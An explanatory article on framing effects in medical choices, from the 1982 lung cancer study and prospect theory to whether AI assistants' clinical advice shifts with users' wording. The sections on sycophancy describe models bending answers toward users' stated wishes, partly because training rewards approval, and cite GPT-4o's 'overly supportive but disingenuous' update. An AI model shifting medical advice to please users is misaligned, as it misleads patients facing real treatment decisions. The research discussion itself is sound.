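# Whether AI assistants' clinical recommendations shift with how the user frames the choice

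## What a frame is, and what counts as a change in the advice

Members of the public often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude whether to have an operation, take a drug or go to the emergency department. Two people who face the same decision rarely describe it in the same way. For example, one may give the chance of surviving an operation while the other gives the chance of dying, or one may ask neutrally while the other reveals which answer she wants. If the assistant advises the first person to have the operation and the second to avoid it, something other than the medical facts may have determined its advice.

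Psychologists call a change of this sort a framing effect, and they have studied it in patients and physicians since the early 1980s. In their experiments, the person who reads the description usually also makes the choice. An AI assistant, by contrast, is an adviser that reads the user's description and returns a recommendation, meaning a course of action such as operating, waiting or going to hospital. It can fail by changing its recommendation when the user has changed nothing that matters, or by keeping the same recommendation when the user has said something that should change it.

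### Surgery or radiation for lung cancer

The classic medical example is a choice between two treatments for operable lung cancer. More patients are alive five years after surgery than after radiation, but some die during the operation or soon after it, whereas radiation carries almost no immediate risk. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked physicians, graduate students and patients with other chronic conditions to imagine that they had the disease and choose a treatment. Some respondents read how many people live, and others read how many die. Tversky and Kahneman reprinted both versions of the figures in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), and they are as follows for every 100 patients.

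| Wording | Treatment | Just after treatment | At one year | At five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Surgery | 90 alive | 68 alive | 34 alive |
| Survival | Radiation | 100 alive | 77 alive | 22 alive |
| Mortality | Surgery | 10 dead | 32 dead | 66 dead |
| Mortality | Radiation | 0 dead | 23 dead | 78 dead |

The death counts are running totals, so the 32 people who have died by the end of the first year include the 10 who died around the operation. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) points out that readers can easily mistake each count for a separate group of deaths. Adding the counts would then give 108 deaths among 100 surgical patients.

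These figures are more than forty years old, and treatment has improved, but the basic trade-off remains. Among Americans aged 80 and over with early-stage disease, *Comparison of surgical and radiotherapy outcomes in octogenarians* (2025) reports worse survival after surgery than after radiation for about seven months, then a long advantage for surgery, with median survival of 67 months against 33. For patients aged 90 and over, *Surgery Versus Radiation for Stage 1A NSCLC in Nonagenarians* (2026) reports five-year survival of 38.3% after surgery and 23.2% after radiation, with surgery already slightly ahead by one year. Neither study assigned patients to treatment at random, and the fitter patients may well have had surgery. The 1982 figures are useful as a test problem because everyone has worked on the same one, but they are not a guide to treatment today.

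### Frames and equivalent descriptions

A frame is one of several ways of describing the same option or outcome. "90 of 100 live through the operation" and "10 of 100 die" are two frames for one fact. They are logically equivalent, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too (Sher and McKenzie, *Framing Effects and Rationality*, 2008).

That is a strict test, and many rewordings that look harmless fail it. Besides switching between living and dying, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues varied whether respondents saw the treatments' names, and whether they saw life expectancy or the chance of being alive at set times. Neither pair of versions is equivalent. Readers who see the word "surgery" can draw on what they know about pain, scars and weeks of recovery, and nobody can work out an average lifespan from three points on a survival curve. Only the swap between living and dying leaves the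 stated facts unchanged, and it also affected how attractive surgery seemed.

Description invariance is the principle that redescribing the same options should not change a choice or a piece of advice. Tversky and Kahneman call it so basic that theories of rational choice assume it without stating it. Their reason is that a patient's survival depends on the treatment, so a change of wording that leaves the outcomes the same is no reason to choose differently.

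They also describe two ways for a decision maker to satisfy the principle. One is to convert every version to a single standard form before judging it, such as by turning all death rates into survival rates. The other is to value outcomes in strict proportion to their probability, so that a fall from 100 survivors to 90 counts exactly as much as a rise from no deaths to 10. An assistant could in theory do either. The conversion takes only subtraction, which any current model can do, so if an assistant's recommendation follows the wording, inability to do the arithmetic isn't the reason.

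Extending the principle from people making a choice to their advisers requires a further step, because the patient picks the frame the assistant receives. Sher and McKenzie reject the simple form of the principle because a speaker's choice between equivalent wordings can carry information.

### Decisions that turn on what the patient values

In the lung cancer case, the better treatment depends on what the patient wants as well as on the survival figures. Of every 100 patients, 10 more are alive just after radiation than just after surgery, and 9 more at one year, but 12 fewer at five years. Two women with the same tumour who both understand these figures can have good reasons to choose differently. One who wants above all to see her daughter married in six months might choose radiation, while one who has a four-year-old and wants to live as many years as she can might choose surgery.

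This kind of choice is a preference-sensitive decision when more than one option is medically reasonable and the best one depends on what the patient values. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients about their attitudes towards the risk of immediate death, and concluded that doctors should choose a therapy for lung cancer by the patient's attitudes as well as by objective survival. Patients may also value things other than length of life. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) studied cancer of the larynx, where radiation offers lower survival than surgery but keeps speech normal or nearly so, and asked how much length of life a person would give up to keep their voice.

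Shared decision making fits such cases. The clinician supplies the evidence, the patient supplies the values, and they decide together. This rules out a doctor who announces the answer, and also one who hands over a page of statistics and leaves the patient to decide alone. OpenAI sets a similar standard for its models in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants them to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company warns equally against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides" what a person really wants.

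### Six things a user can alter

A user can change quite different things by rewriting a request. For example, a woman with operable lung cancer might ask an assistant about the two treatments.

- The wording of the same facts: she writes that 10 of every 100 patients die during or soon after surgery, when she could have written that 90 live through it.
- The leaning of the question: she asks "Surgery is the better option, isn't it?" in place of "Which treatment is better?"
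- The voice and emotion: she writes "I have lung cancer and I can't sleep for worry", where a detached user would write "a 64-year-old patient has operable lung cancer".
- A stated belief: she says that surgery lets air reach the tumour and makes the cancer spread, which is a myth.
- A stated value: she says that being alive for her daughter's wedding in six months matters more to her than her chances at five years.
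- A new clinical fact: she adds that breathing tests last week showed her lungs to be too weak for the removal of part of one.

The breathing test results change the patient's odds, and the wedding affects which of those odds matter to the patient. The myth about air does neither, though the assistant can correct it. Rewording the death rate, asking a leading question or writing in distress does not appear to change the tumour or the patient's aims.

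Some sentences are hard to classify. "I'm terrified of dying on the operating table" is emotional, but it may also report the attitude to early death that ought to decide the case. "My lungs are too weak for surgery" is a belief if the user is guessing and a clinical fact if a doctor has measured them. The assistant sees only text, so it usually cannot check, but it can weigh the evidence the user gives. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that the assistant's answer should, in fairness, also be judged by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the claim later proved true.

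Real messages mix these alterations. "I'm so scared, one in ten people die from this operation, surely radiation is safer?" combines mortality wording, distress and a leading question. If the assistant's answer then changes, nobody can tell which of the three caused it. Researchers who study agreement with users often group such alterations together. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, use the term "user cue" for leading questions, first-person framing, emotional claims, beliefs and preferences. That suits their purpose, because they apply a separate test to decide which shifts are bad. The grouping is too coarse for medical advice, since it puts a false belief, such as a myth about air, in the same category as a preference, such as wanting to be at a wedding.

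### Tone, hedges and reversals

If the assistant tells the sleepless user that her worry makes sense and explains the operation more slowly, but still recommends surgery as it did for the detached user, only its tone has changed. Several recent attempts to measure how far models defer to users separate tone from advice. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a growing distinction between "substantive" deference, where the model's judgement shifts, and "social" deference, such as praise and validation, which can leave the judgement unchanged. The evaluation scheme in *FIGS* (2026) separately scores whether the model's judgements follow the evidence and whether it accurately acknowledges the user's feelings and circumstances. With only the first score, a model that stopped giving way to users and became cold and dismissive would appear to have improved.

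Tone still matters to patients. Li and colleagues note that warmth and validation can make people more confident in flawed reasoning. What the assistant chooses to explain falls between tone and recommendation. It might recommend surgery to two users but mention the 10 early deaths only to the one who sounded doubtful. Both users get the same recommendation, but the other has less information for the decision.

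When the recommendation itself changes, the size of the change matters. The assistant may move to a hedge, which is an answer that doesn't commit to one option. For example, it might recommend surgery under the survival wording but say "both are reasonable, talk to your oncologist" under the mortality wording. It may change the type of treatment, recommending radiation instead of surgery. Or it may reverse its advice, going from recommending an action to advising against it or the other way round, as when "have the operation" becomes "do not have the operation".

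When there are only two options, a change of type and a reversal can be hard to tell apart, because the difference depends on what the user asked. A switch in the recommendation from surgery to radiation is a change of type if she asked which treatment to have, but a reversal if she asked whether to have the operation. Two tests that count "changed advice" may therefore measure different things, and a test that counts hedges will tend to find more change than one that counts only reversals.

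When a question is preference-sensitive and the user hasn't said what she values, a hedge such as "it depends on how you feel about the early risk" may be the best possible answer. A hedge is suspicious, though, if the assistant gives it under one wording and a firm recommendation under the other.

### Sycophancy and training on approval

Shifting an answer towards what the user seems to want, when neither evidence nor relevant values justify the shift, is usually called sycophancy. Its opposite is responsiveness, which means changing a recommendation because the user has supplied a relevant fact or value. Older definitions of sycophancy are looser. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects several, including a model's tendency to repeat back the answer that the user prefers. On that definition, an assistant that says "yes" to "Surgery is the better option, isn't it?" would seem sycophantic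 even if surgery does suit the user's case. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) instead describes validating a correct claim as simply helpful. Li and colleagues address this problem by counting a response as sycophantic only when the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the reasoning gets worse as a result, for example because a false premise goes unexamined or an alternative is dropped.

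A more formal version appears in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026). Write $Q$ for the question, $C$ for the evidence in the prompt, $P$ for a statement that puts pressure on the model without adding evidence, and $\pi$ for the probabilities that the model gives to its possible answers. The model is pressure-independent if

$$\pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) = \pi(\cdot \mid \varnothing, C, Q),$$

which means that it answers just as it would have done with no pressure at all. A second condition requires the model to respond to the evidence, because a model that ignored everything in the prompt would pass the first one perfectly. The paper counts a breach of either condition as sycophancy. That stretches the word a long way: an assistant that hears about the failed breathing tests and goes on recommending surgery is not flattering anybody. It has failed at responsiveness, and the two failures are easier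 to study under separate names.

An assistant might lean towards its user partly because of how developers train it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those marks, then trains the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A rater who already thinks surgery is too dangerous may prefer the answer that agrees with him, and many such comparisons can lead the second model to score agreement highly. Ratings from users can have the same effect. OpenAI trains partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that people click in ChatGPT, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for an update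 that made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous".

Approval may only partly explain why a model changes its answers to suit the user. Shapira and colleagues think the usual account overstates the user's role. In their view, a model revises its answers in light of whatever its prompt contains, including textbook extracts and search results, and it gives too much weight to one such item, the user's unsupported claim. If they are right, training an assistant to resist its users could also make it slower to act on the result of a breathing test.

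## Experiments on how physicians and patients respond to equivalent descriptions

McNeil and colleagues recruited 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians for their lung cancer experiment. In all three groups, people who read how many patients live chose surgery considerably more often than people who read how many die. Naming the treatments also made surgery more popular, as did giving life expectancy instead of the chance of being alive at set times, but neither of these changes is an equivalent rewording.

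The size of the effect depends on which respondents are counted. Macchi and Zulato report that, overall, 75% chose surgery under survival wording and 58% under mortality wording. Tversky and Kahneman report a wider gap for the version that names both treatments, with 82% of 217 respondents choosing surgery under survival wording and 56% of 336 under mortality wording. Those two groups make up less than half of the 1,153 participants, so the narrower gap probably also includes people who saw the treatments without their names. If the groups were otherwise alike, the 26-point gap means that at least a quarter of these respondents would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

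Popular accounts usually quote only the results for physicians, 84% of whom chose surgery under survival wording and 50% under mortality wording. These figures fit Tversky and Kahneman's remark that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or statistically trained business students than among clinic patients. But popular accounts tend to simplify the experiment. In some, the physicians read a single sentence about either 90% survival or 10% mortality in the first month, whereas the actual respondents saw results for both treatments at three points in time. The physicians were also choosing for themselves as imaginary patients, not advising anyone.

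### The disease problem and prospect theory

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), published a year earlier, contains what became the standard example of a framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another of 155 read about lives lost.

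| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people are saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is (28%) |
| Lives lost | 400 people die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die (78%) |

Both programmes save 200 people on average, and the two rows describe the same pair of programmes. Still, most students chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and most chose the gamble when they read about lives lost. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

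Their explanation is prospect theory, a model of how people in fact choose under risk, as opposed to how they should. Its central idea is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some neutral reference point, and that the wording can move this point. In the "saved" version the reference point is 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain. In the "die" version it is no deaths, so every death is a loss. For a gamble that yields outcome $x$ with probability $p$ and outcome $y$ with probability $q$, the theory gives an overall value of

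$$V = \pi(p)\,v(x) + \pi(q)\,v(y).$$

Here $v$ is the subjective value of an outcome and $\pi$ is a decision weight, which replaces the probability but isn't equal to it. The value curve flattens in both directions, so the hundredth life saved or lost changes the value less than the first. The curve is steeper for losses than for gains.

A square-root value function has roughly the right shape and shows how the reversal happens. Suppose that saving $x$ lives is worth $\sqrt{x}$ and losing $x$ lives is worth $-\sqrt{x}$, and leave the probabilities as they are. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only 8.2, so the certain programme is preferable. Losing 400 people for certain is worth −20, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3, so the gamble is preferable. Giving losses twice the weight would double both negative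 values without changing their order.

The decision weights contribute to the same effect. According to the theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. Underweighting a one-third chance of saving everybody makes the gamble less attractive, and underweighting a two-thirds chance that everybody dies makes it less frightening.

People also put a high value on getting rid of a risk altogether. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished experiment by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein on an imaginary vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine more when they read that it gives full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains with identical symptoms than when they read that it works in half of all cases, even though the chance of falling ill is 10% under both descriptions.

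### Why survival wording favours the operation

Positive wording made people more cautious in the disease problem, but in the lung cancer problem it made them more willing to accept surgery, the riskier treatment in the short run. Psychologists call this the reverse pattern, and the problems' different structures partly explain it. In the disease problem, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average result, whereas in the lung cancer problem they choose between two uncertain treatments with different results at different times, so a preference for certainty doesn't by itself determine their choice.

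Tversky and Kahneman explain the surgery result by the flattening of the value curve. Radiation's early advantage is 10 patients in every 100. This looks large as a fall from 10 deaths to none, where the curve is steep, but small as a rise from 90 survivors to 100, where the curve is much flatter. Applying the same square-root curve to all six pairs of figures gives the following differences between the treatments.

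| Time | Survival wording | Mortality wording |
|---|---|---|
| Just after treatment | Radiation ahead by 0.51 | Radiation ahead by 3.16 |
| At one year | Radiation ahead by 0.53 | Radiation ahead by 0.86 |
| At five years | Surgery ahead by 1.14 | Surgery ahead by 0.71 |
| Sum | Surgery ahead by 0.1 | Radiation ahead by 3.3 |

So a reader with this curve, who cared equally about the three dates, would choose surgery under the survival wording and radiation under the mortality wording. The curve is only an illustration, and it exaggerates the effect, since a small majority in the real experiment still chose surgery under the mortality wording. The experiment also poses a difficulty for the theory, which holds that people prize certainty. The survival wording offers a certainty too, because all 100 patients live through radiation. If readers took the figures as their own chances, and not as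 counts of other people's lives, that certainty should have drawn them towards radiation under both wordings.

Macchi and Zulato instead argue that many readers add up the running totals of deaths, because people normally expect each new number to give new information. The survival version doesn't lead to this mistake, because nobody adds 68 survivors at one year to 90 survivors just after treatment.

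They began by repeating the original experiment with 150 students in Milan, split equally among medicine, statistics and other subjects. Surgery was chosen by 81% of students under survival wording and 20% under mortality wording. Several students complained that the numbers didn't make sense. One worked out that the surgical deaths came to 108 out of 100 and the radiation deaths to 101, and chose radiation because fewer people seemed to die.

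Another 180 students saw either the original wording or a repaired one, in which 10 patients die during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. With the original wording, 64% chose surgery in the survival version and 22% in the mortality version. With the repaired wording, 73% and 71% did, a difference well within chance. This counts against Tversky and Kahneman's account, because the repaired mortality version still begins by contrasting 10 deaths with none. If that contrast caused the framing effect, the effect should have persisted with the repaired wording.

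Their last experiment put only mortality figures in front of 430 people online.

| How the deaths were given | Chose surgery | Said the numbers were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running totals, as in 1982 | 17% | 52% |
| "10 die, 22 more, 34 more" | 69% | 11% |
| Separate deaths for each interval | 59% | 11% |

Of the 117 people who chose radiation after reading running totals, 45% said they did so for its long-term results, which are actually the worse of the two options. This is strong evidence of misunderstanding, although Macchi and Zulato acknowledge that people may make up their reasons afterwards.

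Bad arithmetic may not explain all of the 1982 effect. The gaps in Milan, of 61 and 42 points, were far larger than the gap in the original study, so misreading may have been more common there. Earlier studies that gave deaths separately for each interval also had conflicting results. Macchi and Zulato cite one from 2008, with 54 people, in which the framing effect remained, and two from 1987, with 123 and 68 people, in which it did not. Still, a respondent who believes that 108 of 100 patients die is not responding to an equivalent description, but to a false belief about the treatment that needs correcting.

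### Three types of framing

Psychologists commonly divide framing effects into three types, which Irwin Levin and colleagues proposed in 1998. Borracci, Arribalzaga and Thierer (2020) give medical versions of each in *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*.

- In attribute framing, one feature of one thing gets a positive or a negative description. A doctor can tell a patient her chance of getting better with a treatment, or her chance of not getting better with it.
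- In risky-choice framing, the options differ in how risky they are, and the description puts all of the outcomes in terms of gains or all of them in terms of losses. The disease problem is the model case.
- In goal framing, a message urges someone to act and stresses either the benefit of acting or the cost of failing to. "If you have the screening test, you will live longer" becomes "If you don't have the screening test, you will die sooner."

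Attribute framing can use very simple pairs of descriptions. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* describes a trial in which medical students in Croatia read summaries of medical evidence. Some students read that the treatment "was effective for 4 out of 10 people", and the others read that it was ineffective for 6 out of 10.

Borracci and colleagues classify survival and mortality rates as risky-choice framing, alongside the disease problem, although the surgery and disease problems produce opposite results. The surgery problem is more like attribute framing. The survival wording makes surgery's worst feature, its 10 early deaths, look better, while radiation has no early deaths for the wording to soften.

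With goal framing, the better wording seems to depend on the action. *Using behavioral economics to promote advanced directives for end of life care* describes earlier findings that warnings about loss work better for encouraging disease detection, such as mammograms and breast self-examination, while promises of gain work better for encouraging prevention, such as sunscreen use. The effects may be small, though. The review *Presenting Risk Information* pooled the evidence on screening and found that loss wording raised the odds of attendance by a factor of 1.18 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.38). If 50% of people who received a gain message attended screening, about 54% of those who received a loss message would attend.

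Even with the theory, the direction of a framing effect is hard to predict. In *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2010), viewers of a Norwegian television health programme imagined being a 40-year-old man newly diagnosed with high blood pressure. Without treatment, 70 in 1,000 such men would have a heart attack, a stroke or similar trouble within ten years, and the researchers assumed that medication cuts this risk by a fifth. Participants rated how much they cared about avoiding disease, side effects and inconvenience. They then saw one description of the benefits, or none, and said whether they would take the drug.

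| What they saw first | Would take the drug | Would take it after seeing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Number who escape disease over ten years | 55.9% | 39.7% |
| Number who get disease over ten years | 66.4% | 45.8% |
| Number who get disease per year | 62.8% | 48.9% |
| No information | 80.3% | 52.6% |

Carling and colleagues note that prospect theory would seem to predict the opposite of the first two rows. Taking a preventive drug is the cautious option, and the theory holds that people are cautious about gains, so the positive wording should have led more people to choose the drug. But the theory can also predict the observed result. Its value curve flattens as numbers grow, so a fall from 70 cases to 56 looks bigger than a rise from 930 healthy men to 944. Because the theory gives either prediction, depending on which half of it one applies, it explains these results less well than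 it first appears to.

The participants were volunteers, and 59% of them had been to university, compared with 23% of Norwegians. In this group, at least, the wording affected decisions less than whether people saw any figures at all. Switching between positive and negative wording changed the share who would take the drug by about 10 percentage points, while the share among people who saw no figures was at least 14 percentage points higher than in any group that saw them. In every group, people who cared more about avoiding disease than about the drug's drawbacks were more likely to take it.

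### Relative and absolute reductions

A doctor can also describe a drug's benefit to a patient in several numerical formats. In Carling and colleagues' example, the benefit is a fall in risk from 70 in 1,000 to 56 in 1,000.

- The relative risk reduction compares the fall with the starting risk: $14/70 = 20\%$.
- The absolute risk reduction is the fall itself: $7.0\% - 5.6\% = 1.4$ percentage points.
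- The number needed to treat is how many people must take the drug for one of them to benefit: $1/0.014 \approx 71$, over ten years.

Cutting a risk by a fifth sounds more impressive than helping one person in 71. The absolute reduction and the number needed to treat carry the same information, because each is the reciprocal of the other, but neither can be calculated from the relative reduction without the baseline risk. A 20% reduction helps about one person in 71 if 7 in 100 would otherwise fall ill, one in 714 if 7 in 1,000 would, and one in 7,100 if 7 in 10,000 would. "Cuts your risk by a fifth" is true in all three cases, so it isn't logically equivalent to "helps one person in 71", and someone who responds differently to the two may be behaving sensibly.

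Leaving out the baseline can also make a harm look large. In October 1995 a British drug safety committee warned that certain contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The warning went out in letters to 190,000 doctors, pharmacists and others, according to Scientific American's *Knowing Your Chances*. Doubling a risk of one in ten is alarming, but doubling a risk of one in 10,000 adds only one case for every 10,000 women.

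Researchers in Geneva compared several formats in a randomised postal survey of 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recently hospitalised patients. Everyone read about a trial in which the death rate was 4% on a new drug and 6% on an old one, and the new drug had more side effects. They then said whether the new drug was more effective.

| What they read | Doctors who rated the new drug more effective | Patients who did |
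|---|---|---|
| 96% survive, against 94% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| 4% die, against 6% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Deaths fall by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All of these | 69.8% | 71.2% |

Doctors were no less affected by the wording than patients. The first two rows are equivalent, but their results differ by about 16 points, and the relative reduction adds roughly another 25. People who saw every format answered much like people who saw only the two death rates. However, the survey asked how effective the drug seemed, not whether respondents would prescribe it. The new drug was more effective in every version, so the people who said it wasn't after reading the survival figures were wrong, perhaps because two points out of 96 seemed negligible.

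How a drug's benefit is stated can change which drug patients choose. *Applying strategies from libertarian paternalism to decision making* describes patients who had to choose between two equally effective medications. Of these patients, 57% chose the one whose benefit was stated in relative terms, and 15% chose the one whose benefit was stated in absolute terms. The review in *Presenting Risk Information* also found the largest effects when relative risk was compared with absolute risk. Because these formats differ in content, the largest effects in the medical framing literature are not, strictly speaking, violations of description invariance.

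### Imagined choices and real ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people responding to hypothetical scenarios. By 1999, reviewers had gathered twelve articles on randomised trials of framing with doctors, but none of the trials had examined what doctors do in practice. The reviewers also found that potential harm from a treatment, doctors' existing opinions about it, clinical experience and cost could easily weaken or cancel the framing effect.

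Real decisions differ from questionnaires in other ways. *Making the "Right" Health Care Decisions*, an editorial on two related trials by Carling's group, says that solid figures may not exist for the options a patient actually has, and that numbers are one of many influences, including emotion, family and culture. A patient whose father died on the operating table may not care whether her surgeon says 90% or 10%. A 2011 experiment by Woodhead, which separated people who relied on the figures from people who relied on their own experience, is consistent with this. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* reports that survival wording drew the first group towards surgery.

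Framing effects may still occur when the stakes are real. Tversky and Kahneman found similar inconsistencies when their students played for money, though the gambles involved small sums rather than years of life.

Experiments in which doctors advise someone else are rarer but closer to an AI assistant's position. In one survey, physicians considered whether a woman with cancer in one breast should have the healthy breast removed as a precaution. When the question gave an increase in the death rate, 64% recommended the operation, compared with 46% when it gave an equal decrease in the survival rate. So wording can affect what doctors recommend as well as what they would choose for themselves, at least in hypothetical cases.

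### What reduces the effect

If a survival or mortality figure alone misleads, an obvious remedy is to give both. O'Connor, Boyd and colleagues (1985), in *Eliciting Preferences for Alternative Cancer Drug Treatments*, tested this with 208 visitors to an open house at a cancer institute in Ontario and 216 nursing students. Some saw the probability of surviving, some the probability of dying, and some both. Their responses depended most on whether the word "survive" appeared anywhere in the description. This suggests people who saw both figures answered much like those who saw only the survival figure, rather than somewhere between the other two groups.

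Later experiments mostly agree. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, participants who saw survival figures, with or without mortality figures, leaned towards surgery, while those who saw only mortality figures were less inclined to choose it. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* lists a randomised experiment on a choice between a harsher, more effective cancer treatment and a gentler, less effective one. People who read only negative wording liked the harsher treatment less than everyone else did.

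Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, found that people's preferences depended on how many time points the figures covered, even though survival and mortality were always given together. They used the lung cancer figures without naming the disease or the treatments. When the figures covered one month, one year and five years, patients tended to prefer radiation, the treatment that mortality wording normally favours. When the figures covered six time points, both patients and physicians tended to prefer surgery.

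Giving patients both figures is useful because it ensures that they all read the same thing. But it doesn't reveal what they would prefer without any framing, because they can't read about a treatment without reading some description of it. How a language model advises when it is given both figures has to be tested separately.

Carling and colleagues looked for a reasonable substitute. After the first decision, they showed every participant all three presentations and more detail about high blood pressure, then asked again. Only 47% would now take the drug, fewer than in any group the first time. The group that first saw positive wording had come closest to that figure in its initial decision. The gap between participants who first saw positive wording and those who first saw negative wording shrank from about 10 points to 6, so the first presentation still had some effect. Some participants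 may simply have wanted to stick to their first answer.

Borracci and colleagues tested whether statistical training reduces framing effects. They gave medical students and residents in Argentina the same questionnaire on framing before and after teaching them about probability, sampling and effect sizes in their ordinary statistics courses. They analysed answers from 79 students and 93 residents. Several of the effects shrank after the training. Among residents, the goal framing effect on screening disappeared, but the attribute framing effect grew slightly stronger.

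The evidence that training helps is weaker than the paper's title implies. The study had no control group, so practice with the questionnaire could account for some of the improvement. The answers were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't follow individuals from one test to the next. On a problem like the disease problem, the students' odds ratio fell from 1.84 to 0.85, where 1 means no framing effect. The confidence interval for the 1.84 ran from 0.93 to 3.65, so the students may have shown little or no framing effect before training. The residents' ratio hardly changed, from 1.67 to 1.64.

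Knowing statistics doesn't seem to reduce the effect of wording much either. The business students in the 1982 experiment were as susceptible as the clinic patients, and in Macchi and Zulato's first experiment the link between wording and choice was strongest among statistics students.

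## Whether logically equivalent descriptions carry the same information

In the lung cancer and disease problems, many people chose differently when they read the same facts in different words. The usual judgment that they were irrational depends on description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. That principle depends on two assumptions that its critics reject.

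### The argument that framing effects are irrational

The argument assumes that a rational person can rank her options, so one of them is normally best for her. Rewording doesn't change the options, so the same one is best under both descriptions. If she would choose surgery after reading survival figures but radiation after reading mortality figures, at least one of those choices is worse for her than the alternative.

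Many decision theorists find it hard to reject the argument that logically equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, an option's value depends only on its outcomes and their probabilities, so its wording should make no difference. The argument is also convenient for experimenters. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, point out that it seems to let a researcher identify bad choices without knowing anything about what people want.

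Some researchers think the argument that shifting with the frame is irrational fails because it relies on two assumptions. The first is that rational preferences are complete, meaning that every pair of options has a definite ranking. The second, which has received more experimental study, is that the choice of frame gives the reader no information relevant to the decision.

### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

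Sher and McKenzie base their case on the difference between a fact and a speaker's statement of it. A patient who is told her odds learns that her doctor said "90% survive". The statements "90% survive" and "10% die" support exactly the same inferences, but "the doctor said 90% survive" and "the doctor said 10% die" may not, because doctors don't pick their words at random.

Information leakage is what a listener can infer from a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions. Two descriptions are information equivalent if that choice gives the listener no information relevant to the decision. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that information equivalence is the kind that matters. Responding differently to two frames that are only logically equivalent is not necessarily wrong.

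McKenzie and Nelson proposed in 2003 that speakers tend to name whatever has increased, or is more plentiful than expected, relative to a reference point. For example, people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full. This reference point is the usual or earlier level of something. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* notes that it has nothing to do with the reference point in prospect theory.

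Sher and McKenzie tested the idea by having people roll a six-sided die six times and describe the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice, so the outcomes often differed from what the colours suggested. Three black rolls would be more than expected from the first die and fewer than expected from the second. When black came up exactly three times, 83% of people with the first die described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those with the second.

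Listeners seem to pick up on the pattern. In another experiment, participants were given a full cup and an empty cup and asked to pour water from one to the other, then place one of them on a marked spot. Those asked for "a half-empty cup" were more likely to choose the cup that had been full than those asked for "a half-full cup", and follow-up questions showed that they hadn't guessed the experiment's purpose. McKenzie and Nelson found the same with medical treatments. People who read that a new treatment had a 50% survival rate, rather than a 50% mortality rate, were more likely to infer that the old treatment had saved fewer patients.

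*The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman, 2021) describes a tendency among speakers to name the larger part of a whole. If speakers do this, "10% die" is the less usual way to describe a fairly safe operation, and a listener can learn more from it than from "90% live". Frames can also reveal a speaker's attitude. *Speakers' choice of frame in binary choice* (van Buiten and Keren, 2009) found that people who recommend an option mostly describe it in positive terms.

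### Whether these inferences cause the framing effect

Listeners might draw such inferences and still respond to frames for some other reason. According to *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, most researchers prefer the explanation that positive words call up pleasant associations. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) separated the inference from the wording with a scenario about recruiting a basketball player. One group of students read that the player made 40% of his shots, or that he missed 60%, and rated his value to the team from 0 to 10. A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs. Each member of a third group saw both figures for the player and one estimate from the second group.

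| Task | "Made 40%" | "Missed 60%" |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the player after reading one wording | 4.93 | 3.42 |
| Estimate how many shots a typical player makes | 42% | 49% |
| Rate the player after reading both figures and someone else's estimate | 5.50 | 4.46 |

In the last row, the column headings refer to what the person who gave the estimate had read. Nobody in that group saw a one-sided description, but their ratings still differed by about a point, so the inference alone can produce a framing effect. The gap was smaller than in the first row, so associations may also contribute, although the difference between the two gaps could be chance.

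In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect for the player, presumably because they had less need to guess what a typical player does. They responded to survival and mortality wording for a medical treatment as strongly as everyone else, so they weren't resistant to framing in general. The smaller effect for the player is hard to explain by associations, since "made" should sound as pleasant to an expert as to a novice.

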